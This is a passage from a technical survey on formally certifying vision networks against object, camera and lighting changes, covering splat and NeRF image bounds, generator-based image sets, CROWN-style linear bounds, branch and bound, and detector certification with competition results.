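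The program starts at the back and adds one layer at a time. In the paper's example with five points along a line of sight, the brightnesses are 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the opacities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, each uncertain by 0.1 either way. The nested form bounds the resulting brightness between 0.826 and 0.926, while the original sum gives bounds of 0.780 and 1.029. The true range can be checked by hand, because the extremes occur when each opacity is at one end or the other of its range. It runs from 0.827 to 0.926, so the nested form's bounds are almost exact here. The results of 10,000 random samples ranged only from 0.831 to 0.922.

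The method requires a fixed depth order. NeRFs always meet this requirement because their points lie in sequence along the line of sight. Splats meet it when the camera moves without turning, since this changes every depth by the same amount. They also meet it when a tin slides sideways across the camera's view, since its depth stays the same. If the tin might move from behind the mug to in front of it, the program needs the pairwise indicators.

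### How wide the image bounds are

Ji and colleagues measure the gap at a pixel as the Euclidean distance between its upper and lower colour bounds, with each channel on a scale from 0 to 1. If all three channels can take any value, the gap is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2} = \sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, and the pixel is completely unbounded, like the one near the red triangle's edge in the mesh example.

The average gap can be large even when the bounds are tight. Suppose the tin slides by 10 mm either way in an image 160 pixels wide and exactly as tall as the tin. Its two edges sweep 32 of the 160 columns, and each pixel there changes by 0.6 in all three channels, which is a gap of 1.04. Even perfect bounds would therefore have a mean gap of about 0.21.

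For comparison, the group rendered 50 images in each cell of the range and recorded the lowest and highest colours at every pixel. These samples can miss the extremes, so the true gap lies between the sampled gap and the computed one. The table gives mean gaps for camera movements.

| Scene | Camera movement | Splat bounds | NeRF bounds | Sampled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | Yaw, 5.7° | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
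| Chair | Yaw, 5.7° | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Drums | 0.1 m | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Street with trees | 2 m | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Street with trees | 10 m | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Airport | Roll, 1.5° | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Garden | 0.5 m | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Airplane | 2 m | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The NeRF bounds are tighter in every row, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the nested form. The comparison with sampling is approximate because the paper gives one sampled value per row, even though the splat and NeRF versions of a scene are separate reconstructions.

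At the worst pixel, the gap between the splat bounds is at least 1.59 in every row and 1.73 in four rows. Many such pixels do change a lot. In the chair scene, the largest gap among the sampled images alone is 1.72.

The paper's abstract reports "up to 3%" over-approximation error compared with sampling, without defining the error. This figure does not fit the table if it is an upper limit. In the airport scene, the splat bounds exceed the sampled gap by 0.35, or 20% of the largest possible gap. For the 2 m movement in the street scene, the excess is 350% of the sampled gap. The NeRF results are closest, with a difference of zero for the chair and 0.03 for the drums and the garden, so the 3% may describe the best cases.

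These gaps also combine the bounds from all cells of the range, whereas a verifier receives the narrower bounds of one cell at a time. Smaller cells narrow the bounds further. In the earlier paper, Li and colleagues divided the 10 m movement in the street scene into 100 cells and obtained a mean gap of 0.47 in 48 minutes. With 200 cells, the gap fell to 0.41 and the time rose to 82 minutes. The sampled gap was 0.18, so the bounds were still quite loose.

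The computations in the table took between 4 and 35 minutes each, for images of at most 160 by 160 pixels. The splat version of the airport scene took 27 minutes. An image of 640 by 480 pixels has 12 times as many pixels as the airport image, so it would take more than five hours at the same time per pixel.

Li and colleagues also compared their splat method with the interval images of Habeeb and colleagues, using splat scenes trained on pictures of the original meshes. Four of the results, for small changes in the camera's position, show the trade-off:

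| Scene and movement | Splats: time | Splats: mean gap | Mesh: time | Mesh: mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street with trees, 0.01 | 125 s | 0.07 | 222 s | 0.05 |
| Street with trees, 0.02 | 124 s | 0.24 | 251 s | 0.05 |
| Second mesh scene, 0.01 | 105 s | 0.11 | 26 min | 0.11 |
| Second mesh scene, 0.03 | 111 s | 0.32 | 29 min | 0.14 |

The splat method is faster, but its bounds widen much more quickly as the movement grows. Its speed leaves time to split the range of movement into cells. Only the splat method supports camera rotation.

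### Moving an object instead of the camera

A splat scene is a list of separate splats, so moving one object is simple in principle. To shift the tin, the program adds a displacement to the centres of the tin's splats and leaves the others unchanged. Turning the tin would also require rotating the covariance matrix of each of its splats, and the method already performs a similar operation when the camera turns.

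Ji and colleagues tested shifts of two trees in the street scene. The mean computed gap was 0.27 for a displacement range of 0.10, compared with 0.11 in sampled images, and 0.41 for a range of 0.20, compared with 0.25. The paper does not state the unit. The computed gap exceeded the sampled one by 0.16 in both cases, so the looseness did not grow with the displacement. Li and colleagues had earlier shifted the trees by 1 m in front of a fixed camera, and their bounds included the changes in what the trees hid.

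The descriptions of these tests don't make clear whether all the splats in a tree shared one displacement. If each had its own, the bounds would still hold for a tree that moves as a whole, but they would also have to cover trees whose splats move apart. For a solid object such as a tin, this would make the bounds wider than necessary, since it can move in far fewer ways.

The group reports no network certificate for the shifted trees because it ran a classifier, an object detector and a pose estimator only on image sets from camera movement. Some of the camera results also apply to moving objects. The bulldozer, the chair and the drums each stand alone on an empty background, so moving the camera 10 cm to the right produces the same image as moving the object 10 cm to the left. The drums' mean gap of 0.19 therefore also applies when the drums move by 10 cm.

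This equivalence no longer holds once the object stands on a table. If the splats come from photographs of the tin in place, no photograph shows the patch of table underneath it, so the model is unreliable there. The tin's shadow is part of the colour of the table's splats, so it would stay in place when the tin moved. The bounds would be sound for the rendered images, but those images would differ from real photographs of the moved tin.

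Moving an object within a NeRF is harder because the network does not store objects separately. For NeRFs, Ji and colleagues varied the hue and saturation of the whole scene instead. When saturation varied, the bounds were close to the sampling results for the bulldozer (0.10 compared with 0.09) and looser for the chair (0.76 compared with 0.52).

### Composing a scene from separate pictures

A simpler model treats each object as a flat cut-out placed over a background. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, give every object its own picture $Y_i$ and its own mask $\alpha_i$, which is 1 where the object covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere. The program moves each picture and its mask according to the state of the scene, then stacks the layers on the background $Y_0$:

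$$Y = Y_0 \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\alpha_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,Y_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ and $Y_i$ are the mask and picture after the movement. Object 2 covers object 1, object 3 covers both, and so on. The formula resembles the one for splats, except that each layer is a whole object and the order never changes. The background is a complete picture, so whatever a moving object uncovers is already known.

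To bound the result, Estornell and colleagues first apply DeepG to each object separately. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues developed for rotated and shifted pictures, returns linear bounds on every pixel of the picture and the mask. CROWN then combines these bounds according to the formula.

Keeping the bounds linear makes them tighter even for a single tin. As the tin's edge moves across a pixel by a fraction $s$ of the pixel's width, the mask value is $s$, and the pixel's brightness is $0.8s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.6s$, which lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the program used only the fact that the mask value is between 0 and 1, it would bound the tin's part by 0 and 0.8 and the table's part by 0 and 0.2, and so their sum by 0 and 1. The linear bounds are still somewhat loose where two uncertain masks meet, for example where the tin's edge crosses the mug's, because CROWN has to approximate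 the product of the two masks.

One object's movement can also depend on another's. Estornell and colleagues tested their method on Acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms. The first arm's picture rotates by its joint angle, and the second's rotates by its own angle and shifts with the end of the first arm. A mug standing on the tin could be modelled the same way, by adding the tin's displacement to the mug's own.

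The other two tests were CartPole, a cart that balances a pole, and Pendulum. In each, a six-layer network received the image and chose the control action. The program bounded the images, then the actions, then the next state, and repeated this for several time steps. At 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the images for one step took 4.3 seconds for Pendulum, 17.3 for CartPole and 26.2 for Acrobot.

The bounds on the future state loosened with each step and were often looser for larger images, especially in Acrobot. Estornell and colleagues had to train a new network for each image size, so they could not separate the effect of size from that of the controller. They measured looseness in the system's state and reported no pixel gaps, so their image bounds cannot be compared directly with those for splats. Because the networks output actions, the tests also do not bound pose error.

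The fixed layer order is correct for the tin and the mug as long as the tin stays in front. If the mug can move from behind the tin to in front of it, the user has to divide the scenes into two sets, one for each order, and certify each set separately. Representing objects as flat cut-outs is more restrictive. Sliding a flat tin sideways shifts its picture, and moving it closer enlarges the picture. But when the mug turns about its vertical axis, its handle comes into view or disappears behind the body, and shifting, rotating or scaling one flat picture cannot reproduce that.

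## Certifying against images from a learned generator

Some changes in a scene have no formula that a verifier could use. When a cloud passes the window, the tin's highlight dims, its shadow softens and the table reflects less light onto it. To compute these effects, a renderer needs the position of every light source and the reflectance of every surface, which few users have measured. Photographs of the change are often easier to collect, and a generator, a network that outputs images, can learn from them. This generator produces pixel values directly, whereas the layout generators described earlier place objects.

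In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a generator $g$ on pairs of pictures of the same scene, one original and one altered. The generator takes the original picture $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, which selects one version of the change. The image set, which they call a learned perturbation set, contains everything the generator draws as the code ranges over a ball:

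$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

The generator $g$ is part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). During training, an encoder network takes the original and altered pictures and produces codes from which $g$ must reproduce the altered one. Training also keeps these codes close to a normal distribution that depends only on the original picture, so a moderately large ball should contain most of the codes needed to reproduce altered pictures.

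### Verifying the generator and the network together

With $x$ fixed, the generator and the perception network form one longer network, $f(g(z,x))$, whose only input is $z$. A verifier can then bound the output over the ball of codes without treating the pixels as independent, because linear bounds preserve some of the dependence between pixels generated from the same code.

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) applied this idea to line segments between the latent codes of two pictures. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) used a generator trained to give each kind of change its own direction in the latent space, so a segment in that direction contains only that change.

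Image generators often end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1, but many verifiers were built for piecewise-linear networks. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) starts with loose linear bounds on the sigmoid and tightens them only where necessary. If the sigmoid's input for one pixel lies between 0 and 4, its output rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and the straight line between these end points is a sound lower bound. At an input of 2, the line gives 0.74 but the sigmoid gives 0.88. If the verifier returns a counterexample with a brightness of 0.74 at that input, the generator cannot produce it, so the method replaces the line with two segments that meet at 0.88 and runs the verifier again.

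Wu and colleagues trained a CVAE for each of several changes to MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they certified, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. In the table, $\delta$ is the radius of the latent ball.

| Change | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
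| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

These classifiers had ordinary training. Another MNIST classifier, trained partly on generated shears, reached a certified share of 86.6% for shear at $\delta = 0.1$, compared with 62.4% for one with ordinary training on the same 500 test images. Two other training methods gave nearly equal accuracy on generated images, 78.7% and 79.5%, but certified shares of 37.0% and 73.8%, a difference that would not have shown up in tests on images sampled from the generator.

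Despite the paper's title, a program produced all the image changes, and rotation and shear have exact formulas. The results therefore show that the verification method works on small networks, but they are weak evidence about real fog.

### Putting the latent codes inside the network

Verifying a large generator takes a long time. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, avoid most of this work by attaching the latent space to the perception network itself. (LVM stands for latent variable model, a model that represents images by latent codes.) They split the network into early layers $b$, which turn the picture into features, and a task head $h$, which turns the features into a label. Then they train an invertible encoding head $e$ that turns the features into a code of the same length. Because $e$ is invertible,

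$$f(x) = h(b(x)) = h\big(e^{-1}(z)\big), \qquad z = e(b(x))$$

The verifier only has to check $h(e^{-1}(z))$ for every code $z$ in the chosen set. The proof doesn't involve the early layers or the decoder, which generates images from codes. The decoder is still needed for training and for displaying counterexamples.

The set of codes can take three forms. A segment joins the codes of two pictures, such as two views of an object. An axis range varies one coordinate that training has tied to a known quantity, such as the camera's distance. A region is a box around one picture's code.

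The main speed comparison used segments to test a classifier of 64 by 64 pixel face pictures on 100 queries about changes in head pose. With a small decoder in front of the classifier, the verifier proved 61 queries, averaging 6.8 seconds each. With a large decoder, it proved none and left 58 undecided. With the encoding head, it proved 88 to 99, depending on where the network was split, in 0.4 to 2.7 seconds each. For larger ResNet-18 classifiers, including ones for traffic signs and rendered objects, it proved 92 to 96 out of 100.

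These high shares apply to thin sets. Hanspal and Lomuscio describe a segment as a path between two codes, and a new photograph's code will rarely lie exactly on it. They found that training brought the codes of intermediate poses closer to the path, but the certificate does not cover codes that are only near it. For regions, which allow every coordinate to vary, they could certify a radius of at most 0.01, and did so for fewer than 10% of queries.

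Unlike the joined generator, this method gives a certificate that covers any photograph whose code falls in the set, even if the decoder would reproduce that photograph badly. A user can check whether the code falls in the set by running the early layers and the encoding head on the photograph. The decoder matters more for counterexamples, because it is not an exact inverse of the encoder. In the face experiments, only 34% of the decoded counterexamples fooled the classifier. A short search around each code raised this to 100%.

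### Surrogate cameras for controllers

Much of the later work concerns controllers, which turn camera images into steering or braking commands. To prove that a car stops in time, a verifier needs the images for every distance and speed the car might reach, so researchers replace the camera with a generator that takes the car's state as an input. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) joined such a generator to the controller and unrolled several time steps into one network. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) grouped the latent codes by the control action they led to and verified convex regions of them.

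The latent code can make the proof harder. Many of these generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose code is random noise that can change parts of the image unrelated to the car's state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the code, so its generator produces only one image for each state. On four control tasks, this made the bounds on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. The generated images were also closer to the camera's. Because each state has only one image, the proof does not cover variation in lighting, such as the difference between noon and dusk.

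Geng and colleagues also include a training term that favors images that make the controller act as it would on the real ones. When they raised the term's weight from 1 to 100, the image error increased several-fold while the action error barely changed. They avoided such large weights because the generator then fits the controller instead of the camera. A generator trained that way could be misleading for any other controller.

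*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) kept the latent code but gave it a physical meaning. In the colour version of its emergency-braking test, the code is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The generator has 28,591 parameters and was trained on simulated drives. Its images scored 0.823 for structural similarity on held-out drives, where 1 means identical images, compared with 0.489 for a GAN with 3.86 million parameters.

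The same team also improved the verification procedure. For the greyscale version of the test, they divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and used an existing GAN as the camera. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, while the earlier method had left 38% undecided. This took 1,043 hours of GPU time. With the new colour generator, they had decided about 82% of cells after 550 hours. The complete result is therefore for the less faithful camera model, whose images scored only 0.449 for similarity.

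### A latent radius in millimetres

A radius of 0.2 in Wu and colleagues' results table has no unit. The generator in their CVAE receives the code $\mu(x) + u\,\sigma(x)$, where networks compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the original picture and the radius $\delta$ limits $u$ to $\|u\| \le \delta$. As Wu and colleagues point out, the same $\delta$ permits different changes for different pictures and generators. The table therefore does not show whether shear is harder to withstand than fog.

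Suppose a generator learns from photographs in which the tin's sideways displacement has a standard deviation of 5 mm. If it maps its code linearly to displacement, one unit of $u$ moves the tin 5 mm, and a radius of 2 covers 10 mm either way. If the training displacements were four times as large, the same radius would cover 40 mm either way. Nothing guarantees a linear mapping, though. The generator might move the tin 3 mm over the first unit and 9 mm over the second, or use the same coordinate to change the lighting.

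Giving the generator a physical quantity as an input, such as the sun's altitude or the tin's position, gives the certified range a physical unit again, but the picture may not match the requested value. Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition describes a benchmark that tests this match. Its generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the two distances agree closely over small ranges of distance and latent code. The proof would still succeed if the generator drew every vehicle 2 m too close and the second network added 2 m to its estimate.

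### A mug the generator never draws

A mug 20 cm in front of the tin is 80 cm from the camera, so its image is 80 pixels wide, the same as the tin's. A tall enough mug hides the tin completely. Suppose all the training photographs show the mug beside or behind the tin, and the generator has learned to produce only such scenes. The verifier proves that a detector finds the tin in every image generated within a latent radius of 2, and then within a radius of 10.

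Both proofs are valid, but when somebody puts the mug in front of the tin on the real table, the detector reports no tin. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because no code produces that image. The larger radius didn't help because it only added more scenes in which the tin is visible. In the extreme case, a generator that ignores its code always produces the same image, so a certificate of any radius is equivalent to testing the detector on that one image.

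Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator, but reply that a failed proof produces a counterexample, which a person can inspect to see whether the network or the generator is at fault. This helps when the generator produces an impossible image, such as half a mug fused to a tin, but not with the missing mug, because the proof succeeds and there is no counterexample to inspect.

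### Coverage tests on held-out pairs

Missing images call for a different check, which Wong and Kolter provide. They take a pair of photographs $(x, \tilde{x})$ that the generator has not seen in training and search for the code that best reproduces the altered one:

$$\min_{\|z\| \le \epsilon} \; d\big(g(z,x),\, \tilde{x}\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two images. A small result means the image set contains a close match for a real change. The search may miss the best code, but this can only overstate the generator's error.

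Wong and Kolter also prove a theorem about why a well-trained CVAE should pass. Suppose the codes that the encoder proposes for a pair have an average squared error of $E$. Any ball that contains half of their probability must include at least one code with an error of at most $2E$, since otherwise the average would exceed $E$. Training also limits how far these codes lie from the centre of the latent ball, which gives a radius large enough to include such a code. But the theorem takes the training loss for the pair as given, so it cannot replace a test on new photographs.

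One of the datasets has about 1,000 real scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The average error on held-out scenes was 0.006. If this is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical difference per pixel is about 0.08, or 20/255.

An average like this can stay low even when the mug is missing. In a picture of 640 by 480 pixels, a mug 80 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall covers 2.6% of the area. If its brightness is 0.5 and the tin's is 0.8, drawing the tin where the mug should be gives a mean squared error of 0.0023, well below 0.006. The largest difference at any pixel would be 0.3, so a test that used the maximum would detect the omission.

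Even a good match leaves the photograph slightly outside the certified set. One remedy is to allow extra pixel changes of up to $\eta$ around each generated image, as with sensor noise. But misplacing the tin's edge by 0.05 pixels requires an $\eta$ of about 8/255, so the generator would have to position edges very precisely.

For pose estimation, the code that gives the match also matters. A generator might need the input "tin at 4 mm" to reproduce a photograph of the tin at 0 mm. It would pass the nearest-code test, but a certificate with a 5 mm tolerance would then allow a true error of 9 mm. It is safer to feed in the recorded position and compare the resulting picture with the photograph. Akinwande and colleagues tested their braking generator this way, using the recorded distance, speed and sun altitude, and found a root-mean-square error of 0.118, or 30/255, on simulated frames. They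 state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

Passing a coverage test supports a statistical claim only about the conditions under which the pairs were collected. If 300 independent pairs all pass, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of pairs from the same source would fail. If the mug never stood in front of the tin in that source, the 300 passes provide no evidence about that arrangement. To test it, someone has to anticipate the arrangement and photograph it.

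## Running the verifier on a set of images

Once a homography, renderer or generator has produced a set of images, the verifier must bound the network's output over all of them. The strongest current verifiers bound every quantity in the network with linear functions of the input, then split the problem into smaller ones wherever those bounds are too loose.

### Linear bounds through a ReLU

Suppose the tin is black with a white vertical stripe 1.25 mm wide, which is one pixel at a distance of 1 m. As the tin slides by up to 1.25 mm, the stripe leaves one pixel and enters its neighbour. If $\theta$ is the fraction that has crossed over, the two brightnesses are $x_1 = \theta$ and $x_2 = 1-\theta$. A tiny network computes

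$$y = x_2 + \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

which is the brightness of the brighter pixel. The requirement is $y \ge 0.4$, a crude test that the stripe stays visible. It holds, because $y$ is smallest at $\theta = 0.5$, where it equals 0.5.

Only the ReLU needs approximating, because everything else is already linear. Its input is $z = x_1 - x_2 = 2\theta - 1$, which lies between $l = -1$ and $u = 1$. For any ReLU whose input can have either sign,

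$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. If the input can't change sign, the ReLU is linear over the range and needs no approximation.

In the example, the upper line is $(z+1)/2 = \theta$, so $y \le (1-\theta) + \theta = 1$. The lower line gives $y \ge (1-\theta) + \alpha(2\theta-1)$. With $\alpha = 0$, this lower bound is $1-\theta$, which falls to 0 at $\theta = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$, it is $\theta$, which falls to 0 at $\theta = 0$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is 0.5 everywhere, which proves the requirement.

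For a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its two lines. To find a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower line where the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative. Once it reaches the input, a single linear function remains, and its minimum over a box is easy to compute. The limits $l$ and $u$ for each ReLU come from running the same procedure on the earlier layers. The competition verifier α,β-CROWN also adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

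### Keeping the pixels tied to the scene

The proof above used the dependence of both pixels on $\theta$. Their sum is always 1, but if the verifier receives only the range $[0, 1]$ for each pixel, the sum can be anything in $[0, 2]$. Both pixels can then be black, which gives $y = 0$. This is a real counterexample within the box of pixel values, so no choice of slopes and no splitting inside the network can remove it.

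If each pixel is a linear function of the scene parameters, the dependence is easy to preserve. A program adds a layer in front of the network that computes the image from $\theta$, and the verifier treats $\theta$ as the input. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, did this for camera shake and other kinds of blurring and sharpening. If $x$ is the sharp image and $x * k$ the fully blurred one, they verify every mixture

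$$(1-s)\,x + s\,(x * k)$$

where $s$ is the strength of the blur. Every pixel is exactly linear in $s$, so the image bounds add no looseness.

They compared this with an earlier method that gives each pixel its own range, taken from the darkest and brightest pixels nearby. For blur over 3 by 3 pixels, the earlier method proved none of 45 queries on small digit classifiers and none of 50 on a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters. At full filter strength, the new method proved 42 to 45 of the digit queries and 32 to 46 of the ResNet-18 queries, depending on the type of blur or sharpening. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the earlier one is meant to cover every possible 3 by 3 filter with entries between 0 and 1, a much larger set.

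When the tin's edge crosses a pixel, the pixel's value is not linear in the tin's position, so the verifier has to bound it with a lower and an upper line, as in DeepG. Shorter ranges of movement bring the lines closer together.

### Branch and bound

In a large network, the errors of many relaxed ReLUs accumulate, and even the best slopes may leave the requirement undecided. Branch and bound then divides the problem in two and bounds each part separately. One way to divide it is by the sign of a ReLU's input. In the stripe example, $z \ge 0$ means $\theta \ge 0.5$, where the ReLU passes $z$ through unchanged and $y = \theta$. For $z \le 0$, the ReLU outputs zero and $y = 1-\theta$. Both parts give $y \ge 0.5$ without any approximation.

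The verifier drops each part it proves and keeps splitting the rest. Fifty undecided ReLUs could produce $2^{50}$ parts, or about $10^{15}$, so the method is practical only if the verifier proves most parts early. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique that tightens the bounds after each split by including the sign conditions in them.

The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds with optimised slopes, but never branches. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The lack of branching probably explains much of the gap in proofs, although the proposers of several benchmarks had removed the cases that plain CROWN could prove.

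The verifier can also split the input range, which works best when few inputs vary. Brückner and Lomuscio split the range of blur strengths and reached a verdict on every query for the digit classifiers and ResNet-18. For the earlier method, where thousands of pixels vary independently, they split ReLUs because that worked better.

### The cost of cutting the scene into cells

Splitting the scene parameters divides $\Theta$ into cells. An object standing on a table has three parameters: $x$, $y$ and yaw. Ten intervals per parameter give 1,000 cells for one object, and each additional object multiplies the number of cells by 1,000.

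| Objects | Parameters | Cells | Time at one second per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $10^3$ | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 6 | $10^6$ | 12 days |
| 3 | 9 | $10^9$ | 32 years |
| 5 | 15 | $10^{15}$ | 32 million years |

Ten intervals are also rather few. Across a 40 cm area, each would be 4 cm wide, which is 32 pixels of movement. With 2 mm intervals for $x$ and $y$, a single object needs 400,000 cells, which would take nearly five days at one second per cell. A realistic renderer would probably take longer. In the street scene made of Gaussian splats, computing the image bounds alone took about 29 seconds per cell.

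**Adaptive splitting** starts with the whole range and halves only the cells that remain undecided. If a range of 1,024 fine cells contains one difficult point, this takes 21 verifier runs instead of 1,024. The reduction is smaller with more parameters, because difficult scenes tend to form a surface, such as all scenes in which the mug just begins to cover the tin. With ten intervals per parameter, a surface in 15 dimensions can cross about $10^{14}$ of the $10^{15}$ cells, which would still take three million years to verify. The reduction is larger if the output barely depends on most parameters, because the verifier never has to split those.

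Splitting inputs works when there are only a few dimensions. PyRAT, a verifier that can split the inputs of small networks, solved all 186 queries about ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each. But neither the competition nor Brückner and Lomuscio compared adaptive splitting with a uniform grid, so we don't know how much adaptive splitting saves on real perception networks.

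**Objects that do not interact** allow a much larger reduction in work. Because Estornell and colleagues bound each object's picture separately, five objects need 5,000 sets of picture bounds instead of $10^{15}$. Verifying the network gets the same reduction only if its output for the tin doesn't depend on the other objects' pixels, as would be the case for a system that crops out each object and estimates its pose from the crop alone. Five separate problems of 1,000 cells would then take 83 minutes. If a second object can enter the crop, the two must be verified together, and the ten possible pairs need $10^7$ cells, or about four months.

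If a network processes the whole image, its output may depend on a mug on the far side of the table. The verifier can split the tin's parameters without splitting the mug's range, but each bound must then hold for every mug position in that range. The tests by Estornell and colleagues used one network for the whole image and at most two moving parts. They support the saving on image bounds but not the larger saving on network runs.

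Training can also reduce the number of splits. The objective in certified training includes a bound on the worst-case loss, which favours weights that are easy to verify. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 classifiers from the 2026 competition. Their training combined interval bounds with adversarial attacks.

| Network and pixel radius | Accuracy | Certified | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|
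| CNN-7, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The wide network has the lower certified share at the smaller radius, but it may not be less robust. If every undecided case were provable, it would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. The networks trained for the larger radius leave few cases undecided but are much less accurate. These are all pixel-norm results, but DeepG also certified far more shifted digits after robust training, so the benefit extends to at least simple movements.

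### Writing the requirement for each kind of network

For a classifier, the requirement on a cell is that the tin's score beats every other score:

$$f_{\text{tin}}(g(\theta)) - f_k(g(\theta)) > 0 \quad \text{for every other label } k$$

The verifier should bound this difference directly. Bounding the two scores separately loses the dependence between them, just as separate pixel ranges do.

For a network that outputs the tin's $x$, $y$ and yaw, each output $j$ has its own tolerance $\tau_j$:

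$$|f_j(g(\theta)) - \theta_j| \le \tau_j$$

A yaw error also has to wrap around, since 359 degrees and 1 degree differ by only 2 degrees. If a verifier can't relate the output to the input, it can compare the output with the middle of the cell and reduce the tolerance by half the cell's width. For a tolerance of 5 mm and a cell from −1 to 1 mm, proving $|f| \le 4$ mm is enough. VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the competition's file format, may make this workaround unnecessary because it supports linear arithmetic and relations that the old version could not express. Networks that output keypoints need a further step to convert pixels to pose.

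Detectors need a measure of whether a box is in the right place. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by two boxes divided by the area they cover together. If a predicted box has the right size but is $s$ pixels to the side of the tin's true 80-pixel-wide box, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{80 - s}{80 + s}$$

The common IoU threshold of 0.5 allows a shift of almost 27 pixels, or 33 mm at 1 m. A threshold of 0.7 still allows about 18 mm. Limiting the sideways error to 5 mm would require an IoU of at least 0.905, so a certificate that the detector finds the tin is weak evidence that a gripper can pick it up.

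### Proving that a detector cannot lose an object

A detector such as YOLO first produces many candidate boxes. A second step, non-maximum suppression, discards low-confidence boxes and then removes any box that strongly overlaps a more confident one with the same label. This step can leave an object undetected even if the network produced a good box for it.

Suppose one "tin" box is 20 pixels to the right of the tin's true position, which gives an IoU of 0.6 and counts as a detection. A second "tin" box, with higher confidence, is 40 pixels to the right and has an IoU of only 0.33. The two boxes overlap each other with an IoU of 0.6. If the suppression threshold is 0.45, the program removes the first box and keeps the second, so it fails to detect the tin.

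Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, include this step in their requirement. They first compute a range for every number the network outputs. Then they look for a box that satisfies two conditions throughout those ranges:

- it always has the right label, enough confidence and a sufficient IoU with the true box;
- no box that could suppress it has an insufficient IoU with the true box.

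If such a box exists, the detector can't lose the object for any output in those ranges, because either that box survives or another good box replaces it. An optimisation solver checks the conditions exactly.

The output ranges come from sampling. The program draws 30,000 noisy versions of an image and records how far each output moves. It then scales the ranges until they contain the outputs for 5,000 new versions. If the solver finds a possible failure, the program uses up to 2,000 more samples to help decide whether the network's outputs come near it. With one such refinement, a successful verification means, with 98% confidence, that the detector keeps the object for at least 98% of the noise patterns drawn this way.

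Liu and colleagues tested eight full-size YOLO networks with pixel noise of up to 1/255 or 2/255. Their method certified 85% to 97% of the detections that survived a million random noise patterns. Up to 1.4% of the certified detections failed that test, which is consistent with a guarantee that permits failures on 2% of patterns.

The same statistical argument holds for any distribution that supplies independent samples, so a user could sample tin positions instead of noise. The true box would then move with the tin, so the requirement, which Liu and colleagues define for one fixed box, would have to change for each position.

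Full proofs are still limited to much smaller detectors. According to Liu and colleagues, existing formal methods for detectors handle networks with two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three linear ones, and they leave out non-maximum suppression. Even basic bound propagation through a full YOLO network with 640 by 640 pixel images could need more than 5,000 GB of memory. The competition's YOLO benchmark uses 52 by 52 pixel images and a much smaller network, which proposes 845 boxes on a 13 by 13 grid. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 cases, but the requirement covers only the raw boxes.

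### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

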